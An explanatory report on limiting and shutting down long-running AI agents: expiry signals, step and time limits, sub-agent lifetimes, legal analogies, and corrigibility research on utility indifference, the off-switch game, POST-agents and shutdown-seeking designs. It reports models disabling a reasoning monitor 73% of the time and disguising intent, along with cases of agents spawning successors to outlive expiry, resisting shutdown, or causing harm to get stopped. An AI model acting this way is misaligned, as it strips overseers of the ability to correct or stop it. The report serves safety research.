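Hop limits stop data from circling the internet for ever. Each packet, a small unit of data, carries a number of up to 255, and every router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet. This limits how many times two misconfigured routers can send a packet back and forth, and it doesn't require information about who sent the packet or why.

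The same idea could end the loop in which the supplier agent and a supplier's automatic reply keep answering each other. Each email would have to carry over the count from the one before. The internet's own limit wouldn't stop the loop, because every new email travels in new packets.

### Programmed death by default

Many cells in an animal's body also stop by default, destroying themselves unless they keep receiving chemical signals to stay alive. This process is called apoptosis. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt, a computer scientist at the University of Ulster, and Hinchey, who worked at NASA, proposed a similar arrangement for software agents. The book chapter *Apoptotic Computing* dates the project to 2002 and gives its long-term goal as "Programmed Death by Default" for computer systems.

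Sterritt and Hinchey retell an anecdote about a server called omega. Its operators had shut it down and moved its work to other machines. When they gave the name to a new computer a few years later, it began to receive email, some of it three years old, that other machines had been holding until omega came back. A program that moves between computers could arrive just as late, with valid credentials, and without any malfunction install an upgrade that was long out of date and that nobody wanted any more.

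Systems already sent a heartbeat signal, which means "I am alive", and a pulse signal, which means "I am healthy". Sterritt and Hinchey added a "stay alive" signal, which a supervisor sends to an agent as long as the agent behaves properly and its work still fits the circumstances. This signal depends on the supervisor's judgment, whereas a supplier agent could keep sending the other two for years after its company had stopped needing it.

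Their main example was a proposed NASA mission in which 1,000 tiny spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. Some craft, called rulers, would direct the others. A ruler would stop sending the stay-alive signal to a craft that was damaged or whose behaviour endangered the mission, and would request a replacement. It would do the same after several months, when a craft's batteries could no longer recharge properly.

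A self-destruct command is less dependable than a stay-alive signal because it has to get through when something has gone wrong. A system that needs a stay-alive signal stops if it loses the connection. But anyone who can jam the signal can shut the system down, and anyone who can forge it can keep the system running. Sterritt and Hinchey presented the proposal as a concept and reported no experiment, so it is unclear how often such agents would shut down by accident. Sterritt makes the same case for robots in *Apoptotic Robotics*.

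A system can keep running even if every agent in it expires. *Autonomic and apoptotic, aeronautical and aerospace systems*, a US patent (Hinchey and Sterritt, 2015), describes a system that automatically creates a replacement when an agent self-destructs. That makes sense for a swarm of spacecraft, but if a company gave each supplier agent one month and replaced it automatically, the deployment as a whole would have no end date.

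### Limits on actions, time and impact

Subscriptions already give some programs a checkpoint, as Zittrain and colleagues discuss. Someone has to keep paying, and the payments can be traced to a person if there is a problem. There is no such checkpoint when someone prepays for years of an agent's operation.

Zittrain's step limit, which only a person can lift, is based on the internet's hop limit. Different kinds of agent could have different limits. Each agent would carry a visible label, so that website operators could be wary of one with a million steps left. Lawmakers could encourage labelling by capping the liability of those who do it. In a 2024 *Atlantic* article, Zittrain suggested limits on an agent's actions, its time or its impact.

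Limits on actions and limits on time catch different problems. If the supplier agent may make 500 edits before someone has to renew it, a runaway loop will use them up within hours, but an almost forgotten agent that makes one edit a week will keep running for more than nine years. A 90-day limit would catch the forgotten agent but might let the loop make thousands of edits first. A limit on impact would be closer to what the company cares about, but impact is harder to count, since one changed bank account can cost more than 500 corrected postcodes.

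*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves that an agent with a budget R that uses at least c on every step can take at most R/c steps, rounded down. With 100,000 tokens and at least 500 per step, the limit is 200 steps. If some steps use none of the budget, or if the budget can refill, the proof fails and the agent may never stop.

Banu compares the step counter to telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide, and adds a way to reset the counter for trusted agents. The reset makes it practical to keep a useful agent, but the counter then no longer guarantees that the agent will stop, because the limit is only as reliable as the decision to trust the agent.

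A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) recommends giving each agent a limited number of disruptive actions per time window, with an allowance that refills without anyone having to renew it. This slows down a runaway agent, which may give people time to notice it. But the agent never has to stop, and an allowance of 50 edits an hour still permits 438,000 a year.

### Sub-agents and copies

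An agent may start other agents to do part of its work, and these sub-agents can keep running after the agent supervising them has gone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends passing every shutdown signal down to the sub-agents. It also recommends time limits, so that an orphaned sub-agent shuts itself down, and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once.

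Harnesses differ in what happens when a supervisor disappears. In *L3M* (2026), retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, and removes their authority to run. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness whose sessions continue after the program used to start them disconnects. This lets someone close a laptop during a long job, but it also means that a lost connection can't serve as the missing signal that triggers a shutdown.

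A time limit on each agent doesn't necessarily limit how long the whole system runs. If every agent gets 60 minutes and starts a successor just before its time is up, the system keeps running indefinitely, even though each agent expires on time.

*EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for agents built on small models, gives a sub-agent half of its parent's time by default. If that rule applied in every generation, the times would be 60, 30, 15 minutes and so on. Even if each agent started its successor at the last moment, the whole line would last less than 120 minutes. In general, if each generation gets a fraction f of its parent's time T, the total is:

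T + fT + f²T + … = T/(1 − f)

If f is 0.9, the total rises to 600 minutes. EffGen lets developers set f as high as 1, and at that value the line has no bound unless something else limits it.

A simpler rule is for every sub-agent to inherit its parent's end date. An agent that expires at midnight on 31 March could start any number of sub-agents, but none would run past that time. The rule works only for sub-agents started through the harness. If an agent obtained a computer elsewhere and copied itself there, the copy might have no end date. Reid and colleagues say that such replication is at the edge of what a company deploying agents can control. They suggest capping spending and resources, and using models that aren't capable enough to replicate this way.

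An agent can also renew itself by restarting. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that save their progress, clear their memory and continue the same task with a fresh context. The operating system treats the restarted agent as the same process, with the same identification number. A time limit tied to that number would keep running, but one stored in the program's memory would start over.

### How law treats other things that do not tire

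Lawmakers have dealt with this problem before with landmines, which can kill people decades after soldiers lay them. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines, lets armies scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if the mines expire. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, usually because a battery runs down, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

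If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct on time, but only ten to still work after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable 99% of the mines that fail to self-destruct. For hand-laid mines that don't expire, the protocol requires a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. An army can choose between mines that expire and mines it supervises, and a company could face the same choice with its AI agents.

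The protocol is still in force, but the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire. Five European countries, including Finland and Poland, have recently withdrawn from the convention. The remaining members don't consider a mine acceptable just because it expires, since it can kill a civilian on its first day.

A battery-powered mine and a forgotten AI agent both keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has left. The mine's battery runs down without anyone's cooperation, but the agent's expiry depends on software and permissions that somebody can change. The consequences of expiry also differ, because a mine that expires early may leave a gap in a temporary defence, while a company may need its supplier agent for years.

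Satellites have to be able to stop transmitting, because their signals can interfere with others. The international Radio Regulations require each satellite to have equipment that stops its transmissions immediately on command from the ground. The American regulator requires "definite cessation" and accepts battery life, timers or ground commands as ways to achieve it. In 2025 it proposed replacing the part of its rulebook that contains this requirement.

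In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands but kept transmitting as it drifted past other satellites. Its operator could not switch it off for eight months. In December it lost its orientation towards the sun, its battery drained and its computer restarted, after which it responded to commands again. An agent in a data centre has no battery that drains if it stops responding to commands, but a prepaid account could cut it off when the money ran out, as long as the account was not topped up automatically.

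Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, can be even harder to stop. A blockchain keeps copies of the program on many computers, and Zittrain doubts that people could, or should, shut down a whole blockchain to stop one program. A way to stop the program therefore has to be in its code from the beginning.

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to have a way to terminate their execution and to include functions that can stop or interrupt them. Most smart contracts have other purposes, so the rule doesn't cover them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the article. Like the satellite command, Article 36 provides for an off-switch but not for expiry, so a contract that everyone has forgotten can keep running. The supplier agent is easier to stop, since the company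 can change the agent's harness after deployment.

Trusts raise the question of how long a dead person's instructions should bind the living. Under the traditional common-law rule against perpetuities, an interest in property had to become certain within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. England and Wales replaced this in 2010 with a period of 125 years for most new trusts. Some American states, such as South Dakota, have abolished the rule and allow trusts to last for ever.

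Charitable trusts can also last indefinitely, but courts and regulators can redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible or outdated. A private trust to maintain a particular grave has no beneficiary who could ask to end it, and English law generally limits it to 21 years. The supplier agent resembles the grave trust because it serves a purpose rather than a particular person. But trustees have legal duties and can ask a court for guidance, while nobody has that responsibility for an agent's instructions unless the company appoints someone.

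### Why renewal helps when age makes no difference

Replacing an agent with an identical one doesn't prevent failures if the agent's hazard rate is constant. Renewal can still help if somebody checks the agent's work first, because the check shortens the time a hidden fault lasts.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per day, and people find and repair them only at inspections T days apart. The chance that a fault arises between two inspections is about λT, as long as this is small. On average it arises halfway through, and then lasts for the other half. The share of time the agent spends in a faulty state is therefore about:

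λT × 1/2 = λT/2

With λ at 0.0001, the agent is faulty 0.15% of the time under monthly inspections (about half a day a year) and 1.8% of the time under yearly inspections (nearly seven days a year), although faults arise equally often in both cases.

Inspections cost money, so more of them isn't always better. Suppose each inspection costs $100, each faulty day costs $1,000, and the chance of a fault starting on any given day is λ = 0.0001. With T days between inspections, the average daily cost is 100/T for inspections plus 1,000 × λT/2 for faults. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at about 45 days. It is then about $4.50 a day, compared with about $18.50 for yearly inspections.

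A lease also limits how long an abandoned agent runs. If its owner leaves at a random time and nobody else renews it, a yearly lease lets it run for another six months on average. A monthly lease reduces this to about 15 days.

### Renewal without a decision

The calculation assumes that the inspector finds every fault. If each inspection finds a fault with probability d, a fault lasts on average:

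T × (1/d − 1/2)

If an inspector checks the agent monthly but catches only one fault in ten, each fault stays in place for about 285 days, and the agent is faulty roughly 2.8% of the time. A careful inspection once a year reduces that to 1.8%. If a program renews the lease without inspection, the chance of catching a fault, d, is zero, and any fault stays in place indefinitely.

Short leases can make this worse by causing approval fatigue, so a yearly renewal that takes an hour may be more useful than a monthly one that takes a click. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known errors into the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which would give the company an estimate of d.

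Web certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right site, show how shorter expiry periods lead to automatic renewal. In March 2026 the industry cut the maximum life of a new certificate from 398 days to 200, and it plans to reach 47 days by 2029. Few organisations will want to renew by hand every six weeks, so programs will do it. These programs check that the server still controls its web address, but not whether anyone still wants the website.

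Certificates and credentials have short lives partly because cancelling them is unreliable. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider, there is no dependable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Decentralised systems therefore issue credentials that expire quickly, but this suits long-running agents badly because they have to keep getting new ones. The company running an agent could let a program renew the agent's credentials every day, but only until a date that a person has to extend.

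### Expiry at a bad moment

On 6 December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service because a certificate had expired in network software from the Swedish company Ericsson. The software had not worn out, and nobody had decided to stop it.

The supplier agent could do smaller damage if its credentials expired after it had deleted an old bank account but before it had entered the new one. The harness can prevent this by starting a task only if the agent has enough time left to finish it. It could also stop taking new emails on the expiry date and give the agent another ten minutes to finish the current one. The extra time needs a fixed limit, or a task that never ends will keep the agent running.

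Some systems can't stop safely in the middle of their work. A robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy load may drop it on someone. If an aircraft's permit runs out in flight, its engines have to keep running, so expiry has to prevent the next take-off. Designers of such systems need to specify both when the system expires and what it does then.

### Agents that plan beyond their own end

An agent that values only the rewards it collects itself has little reason to resist shutdown just before a fixed end date that it can't change. But if an agent values accurate records no matter who keeps them or when, it has a reason to arrange for the work to continue after its own shutdown.

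Suppose the agent has ten steps left and a discount factor of 0.999. A successor that kept the records accurate forever, at a value of r per step, would be worth about 990r to the agent, as much as it would gain from removing its own expiry date. To keep the records accurate after it expires, the agent could start a new agent, schedule tasks, or leave instructions in the database for another agent to find.

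Limiting an agent's permissions still lets it take into account what happens after its end date. The harness can block it from creating agents or scheduling work beyond its own expiry. If a designer instead gave the agent a goal that covered only results before that date, it would have no reason on its last day to prevent a fraud that would happen the following week, or to leave the records in good order.

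The agent may still be able to email staff to ask for renewal. The request might be sensible, since the agent may know about unfinished work that nobody else has noticed. But if the person deciding relies only on the agent's account of its work, they won't learn of any mistake the agent has missed or left out.

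## Designing agents that accept being switched off

A company can limit an agent's ability to resist shutdown, but the supplier agent needs to email staff and edit records to do its job, and it could use either permission to interfere. Researchers have therefore looked for goals and training methods that would give an agent no reason to interfere. As before, saying that an agent wants or prefers something means only that it acts as though it does.

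The term for what they are after comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and colleagues. Thorstad lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

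An agent that just does nothing when someone tries to switch it off meets only some of these conditions. If the supplier agent were corrigible and noticed that its stop button was still connected to a server the company scrapped last year, it would report the problem. The last two conditions matter more the longer a system runs, because there is more time for the switch to break or for the system around it to change.

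Thornley has a narrower aim, which he calls shutdownability. The agent must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it must not try to prevent or cause the press. It must also do its job well the rest of the time, since developers might otherwise choose a more useful agent that nobody can stop.

### Compensating the agent for stopping

Stuart Armstrong proposed an early idea called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's goal so that the agent always expects the same value from shutting down as from carrying on.

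Let N be the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, S the value it expects if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. Without a correction, its prospects are worth (1 − p)N + pS, so it gains from lowering p whenever N is greater than S. The correction adds N − S if somebody presses the button:

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The agent's expected payoff no longer depends on the chance of a press. If the supplier agent expects 91r from continuing and nothing from stopping, the correction is 91r, so the agent has no reason to use any resources to avoid a press.

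The agent also has no reason to give up any reward to keep the button working. Suppose a cable comes loose and the agent could fix it in one step, giving up a reward of r. Fixing it would lower N from 91r to 90r, so the agent leaves the cable alone. The agent might even remove the switch for an unrelated reason. If the program that receives stop orders slows the agent's work by 1%, closing that program raises N, and the agent gives no weight to the lost ability to stop it.

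The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, because its prospects depend only on N. It could delete a supplier's old bank details two seconds before a shutdown, even if it needs ten seconds to enter the new ones. A designer could add separate rewards for maintaining the switch and for never leaving a record half changed, but would have to think of each requirement in advance.

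### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. This uncertainty gives the agent a reason to let the person switch it off.

Suppose the supplier agent is considering a new way of matching invoices to suppliers. It estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 to the company and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. It can make the change at once, switch itself off, or propose the change and let a supervisor decide whether to stop it.

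- Making the change is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a supervisor who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops every bad change.
- If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

The agent does best by deferring to its supervisor, although nobody programmed it to obey. She has information that it lacks, and it can use that information only if she can stop it.

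This reason weakens as the agent becomes surer of itself. The table keeps the supervisor's error rate at 10%.

| Agent's belief that the change is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 96% | 8.8 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

When the agent is more than about 95% confident that a change is good, it expects to do better by acting at once than by deferring to its supervisor, because she is then more likely to block a good change than to catch a bad one. If the supervisor never made mistakes, deferring to her would be at least as good as acting, whatever the agent believed.

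An agent that runs for years and keeps learning could therefore lose the uncertainty that made it defer, possibly quickly. Suppose a successful trial of the new method is four times as likely if the change is good as if it is bad, and the agent starts with odds of 3 to 2 that the change is good. One success raises those odds to 6 to 1, and a second raises them to 24 to 1, or 96%.

If the change is good, nothing is lost when the agent stops deferring, but the agent may become confident for bad reasons. If a tired supervisor approves everything, the agent may take her long record of approvals as evidence that its judgment is sound. Deferring to her also becomes less valuable. If her decisions were no better than a coin toss, the agent would stop deferring at 67% confidence instead of 95%.

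*The Veto Variable* describes the same loss of deference in agents that treat their objective or their own competence as settled. An agent that knows exactly what the company wants can still have a reason to defer if it expects the supervisor to catch its mistakes in carrying that out. Designers could also have the agent assume that the company's wishes change, so that it gradually gives old evidence less weight. The agent would then never become certain of those wishes, but it would also keep asking about matters the company had decided long ago.

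Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out the more basic limitation that the result holds only for an agent already trying to achieve what a person wants. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. An agent that valued only the number of records it processed would learn nothing useful from the supervisor's objection. Hudson also notes that the agent may not defer when it and the person each have only part of the relevant information.

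Conitzer adds in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people have to act on their judgment. A company that suspects its agent of making mistakes may keep it running anyway because it saves so much money.

### Learning from interruptions

A company may want to interrupt an agent many times without switching it off permanently. If the agent is still learning, it may learn to avoid whatever gets it interrupted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

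Suppose an agent learns by trial and error and can start on either of two jobs. Correcting postcodes is worth 6. Changing a bank account is worth 10 if the agent finishes and nothing if it drops the job. Because changing bank accounts is risky, a supervisor makes the agent drop half of those jobs.

Many learning methods score a step by adding up its immediate reward and the score of what comes next. They differ in what they count as "next":

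- SARSA, a standard method, uses the action that actually followed. Half of those were worth 10 and half were worth 0, so starting a bank account change scores 5. The agent switches to postcodes.
- Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, even if the supervisor forced a different one. Starting a bank account change scores 10, and the agent keeps doing it.

The Q-learning agent does not treat the interruptions as evidence about which job is better. Orseau and Armstrong considered Q-learning safely interruptible for this reason, and they modified SARSA to make it safely interruptible too. The supervisor does have to let the agent finish some jobs, because if she stopped every one, it would never learn that finishing is worth 10.

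Hudson objects that the approach works only if the agent's model of its environment leaves out the agent itself and the signals that stop it. That omission may be acceptable for a simple robot, but a language model can read about off-switches and may have access to its harness's files.

The supplier agent's parameters don't change as it works, so neither method applies to it directly. It could still learn the same bad lesson through its memory. After enough interruptions, it might write in its notes that bank account changes usually get cancelled and that postcode changes are a better use of time. The harness could reduce this risk by marking these jobs as interrupted rather than failed, and leaving them out of any summary of what has worked.

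### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own proposal starts with almost any goal and constructs a version of it under which the agent accepts correction. It covers changes to the agent's goal as well as shutdown, and it works as follows:

1. The designer gives the agent a free option to refuse any order that arrives through the official channel.
2. For each action, the agent or its training system estimates how much the original goal would gain in the long run if the agent took that action and refused all orders.
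3. The agent receives this estimate as its reward as soon as it has chosen, before the action takes effect. It cares only about this immediate reward, so its discount factor is zero.
4. The agent gets a small bonus if it chose to accept orders instead of refusing them.

Letting an agent refuse orders without penalty helps make it obedient, because more elaborate ways of avoiding shutdown, such as disabling the channel, then waste effort and have a lower estimated value. Refusal becomes the only form of resistance worth considering, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing.

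Suppose the supplier agent's work over the coming year is worth 100, and there is a 10% chance that someone will order it to stop before it has done anything. The agent could disable the channel first, which would reduce that value by 2. The last column uses a bonus of 1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and refuse orders | 100 | 100 |
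| Work, and accept orders | 90 | 101 |
| Disable the channel, then refuse | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the channel, then accept | 98 | 99 |

The agent refuses shutdown orders under its original goal. If the company forbids refusal but changes nothing else, the agent disables the channel, because doing so yields 98 instead of 90. A large reward for accepting a shutdown order could lead the agent to provoke one. After the transformation, it works normally and accepts any shutdown order it receives.

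An agent that cares only about its immediate reward can still be useful, because that reward includes a prediction of the long-run results. Hudson proves that, until an order arrives, the transformed agent pursues the original goal as well as the untransformed one does. Giving the reward before the action takes effect also removes a reason for the agent to tamper with its reward system, because any tampering would come too late to change the reward.

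The proof requires that the original goal not value its own preservation and that blocking the channel leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Otherwise, the transformed goal would give the agent no reason not to block it. As with utility indifference, the estimates assume that the agent never stops, so a penalty that applied only at shutdown would never affect them. Hudson suggests putting the need for a harmless shutdown into the original goal. For the supplier agent, that would have to be a rule that applies all the time, such as never leaving a record half changed.

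An extended version covers any new agents that the original agent creates. It lets the original agent refuse orders on their behalf too, and penalises it for creating agents that aren't corrigible. Designers need a list of the actions that would create such agents, and Hudson doesn't claim to have a complete one.

In a small simulated world, a learning agent had to reach a target by crossing tiles that sometimes triggered a shutdown. Some tiles stood for the official channel and others for an unauthorised one, and the agent could disable either kind by pressing a button. Hudson wanted it to disable only the unauthorised tiles and to accept an official shutdown order if one came on the way. The transformed agent usually did this. Agents trained with the ordinary goal, with extra rewards for accepting shutdown, or with acceptance built in almost never did.

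Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions also mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate was 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

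The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks. An agent that accepts shutdown can pursue a bad goal as hard as before, and someone still has to notice and order the shutdown. This experiment also gave the models their goal only as a description in the prompt. Hudson expects training on the transformed rewards to have a more robust effect, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

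*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that don't care how long they run. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. This violates the completeness condition in Thornley's earlier theorems.

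Thornley expects this to be easier to train than a direct aversion to resisting shutdown, because a program can measure how long an agent runs. Whether an action counts as resistance is harder to determine because it depends on what people want. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that does such good work that the user wants to keep it is not.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. This raises the worry that the agent might resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a capable agent will never be completely sure when it will stop, so it could run for any length of time whether it resists or allows shutdown. The choice affects only how likely each length is, and the agent can have a firm preference between resisting and allowing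 shutdown.

His example is an agent that makes paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Long life | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. But resisting means losing a paperclip whether the agent's life turns out to be short or long. A POST-agent has no reason to give up that paperclip, because all it gets in return is a better chance of a long life. Thornley compares it to a customer who likes every ice cream flavour on a prize wheel equally and so won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

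He calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length of life more likely than another. He proves that neutrality follows from POST and some further conditions that he expects capable agents to meet. A neutral agent allows shutdown as long as every way of resisting requires it to give up something it values. The argument still works if the agent's other preferences are badly wrong, as in the paperclip example.

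Training uses a reward that Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins, and can choose a short life or a long one each time. Its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length:

reward = L^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. c is the value of the coins it collects, and m is the highest value it could have collected in a life of that length. L is a number between 0 and 1.

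Suppose L is 0.9, the agent can choose a long or a short life, and it chose the long one in three of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, a perfect long life earns 0.9 and a perfect short one earns about 1.11. The agent can't see or remember what it chose before, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and collect as many coins as possible in that time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with this reward in gridworlds, simple games played on a board of squares. Each board had coins of different values and a button that delayed shutdown. On boards they hadn't seen in training, agents trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, out of a maximum of 1. An agent choosing between two lengths would score 0.75 if it picked one of them about 79% of the time. The agents also scored 11% and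 18% higher for usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because the randomness kept them from learning the training boards too closely.

The researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between lives. Before training, Qwen chose the long life more than 99% of the time. Afterwards it chose each length about half the time and almost always picked the better life of that length.

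In a separate test, the models could pay for a longer life, as in the paperclip example. Training had not included this kind of choice. The average probability of paying fell after training from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Paying was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions before training and to 1% or fewer afterward.

How reassuring this is depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always gives the most likely answer, it almost never gives something up to influence its shutdown. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, Qwen would do so in 30% of choices, and would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent choices. Llama also generalized too far, becoming reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length of life.

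### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent, one with no preference about how long it runs, will waste opportunities. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and reach more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time.

Suppose a short life is worth 2 coins and a long one is worth 6. The ordinary agent collects 6, and the neutral one averages 4. If the long life is worth 1,000 coins, the ordinary agent collects 1,000 and the neutral one averages 501. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent always averages at least half of what it could have had, but with ten, only one of them valuable, it might average a tenth.

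The usefulness scores don't reveal this loss because they compare the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in the length of life it chose. A perfect short life and a perfect long life both score 1. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that this isn't what people usually mean by usefulness. Its authors chose the measure because an agent that maximised its total coins would have to prefer longer lives, and such an agent might resist shutdown. The authors plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense later.

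Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes. This person reasons that he would rather have kept his money whether or not he goes to jail, but he overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered an objection of this kind. The reasoning fails for the tax dodger because he prefers being free and poorer to being in jail and richer. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

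That defends the agent's consistency but doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint about performance, because the company does have a preference. Thornley's partial answer is that a capable agent in the real world would be neutral between probabilities and wouldn't choose at random how long to run, so the losses in the gridworld may exaggerate the problem. He argues that such an agent can be useful because it pursues its goals as if certain it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

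An agent's neutrality about how long it lasts is still a drawback in a system meant to run for years. Suppose the supplier agent's server is failing, and the agent could spend a minute moving its files to a new one. If the only benefit is that the agent will last longer, a neutral agent won't move them. The company can avoid this by giving the job to ordinary software, or by rewarding backups as part of the agent's work, so that upkeep doesn't depend on a preference to keep running.

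Hudson raises a different problem. A neutral agent ignores how likely each length of life is, so it may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. If tonight's shutdown has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the supplier agent might spend its last hour preparing next month's invoices instead of handing over its work.

Neutrality also doesn't prevent an agent from creating others. One author of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes in an online reply that a POST-agent would create sub-agents if that looked worthwhile for every length of life. The author adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing. But a sub-agent built on a different model might not have been trained to be neutral.

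### Agents that aim to be shut down

A designer could also make shutdown the agent's goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) described an agent whose rewards are negative while it runs and zero once it stops. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

*Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2025) discusses ways of getting work out of an agent whose goal is to be shut down. The company could keep the shutdown button out of the agent's reach and offer access in exchange for completing a task. If the agent became dangerously capable, it could reach the button by itself and would then shut down.

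Conitzer develops this into a safety valve. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed-off software environments). The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to break out of it, and the shutdown button is just outside it. If the worry is free access to the web, for instance, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. An agent that can't get out has a second goal, to do its job well.

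The danger is that the agent finds a harmful way to get itself stopped. Conitzer's extreme case is an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. The agent might also launch other AI systems beforehand to keep it off, or spend a long time making sure its plan can't fail.

A less dramatic way for an agent to get itself shut down is to behave badly. Suppose the company promises to shut the supplier agent down after 30 days of good work, but would stop it within an hour if it began paying the wrong people. If the agent discounts by 0.1% an hour, shutdown in 30 days is worth 49% of its full value and shutdown in an hour is worth 99.9%, so the agent would do better by sending money to the wrong accounts. The company could refuse to shut down an agent that misbehaves, but then it couldn't use the off-switch when it most needed to.

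Conitzer's design avoids this if pressing the button is always easier than doing harm. That may be possible for an agent that could become dangerous only by gaining new abilities. But the supplier agent can already do harm with its ordinary permissions, since saving the wrong bank account is no harder than saving the right one. If the button were just as easy to press, the agent would press it before doing any work.

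Conitzer lists the assumptions that a proof of safety would need. Designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and provide an easier way out for each. AI systems would have to improve gradually enough that a weaker one could press the shutdown button before a dangerous one exists. The weaker system would have to press it at once, and people would have to respond by not building a stronger one. He considers these assumptions strong, and worries that after each shutdown people would just make the inner sandbox harder to escape.

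An agent may find a way out after it has worked for years and people have come to depend on it. A 0.1% chance of this each month would add up to about 11% over ten years. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve, so that more time doesn't help it.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it assumes | What it costs | Does it still work without a time limit? |
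|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Designers can calculate the right compensation for every action | The agent has no reason to maintain its switch or prepare to stop | Yes, until the switch breaks |
| Off-switch game | The agent wants what people want, and its overseer judges well | Delays, and good actions that the overseer blocks | Only while the agent stays uncertain |
| Safe interruptibility | The agent learns in a suitable way and doesn't take its own switch into account | Little, if enough work goes uninterrupted | Yes, under the same assumptions |
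| Corrigibility transformation | Predictions are accurate, and blocking orders takes some effort | Nothing before an order arrives, in theory | Yes, if the predictions stay accurate |
| Equal-length preferences | Resisting always costs something, and training carries over to new situations | Work lost when a longer life would be useful | Yes, but the agent won't pay for its own upkeep |
| Shutdown as the goal | Stopping is easier than doing harm | Effort spent on trying to stop, and perhaps harmful behaviour | Poorly, because open-ended work conflicts with the goal |

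For an agent with no end date, the corrigibility transformation looks the most promising in theory, because it doesn't depend on the agent staying uncertain and has no built-in penalty for long operation. There is more evidence from training language models for equal-length preferences, but only from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Neither design has yet been tested on an agent that works for months.

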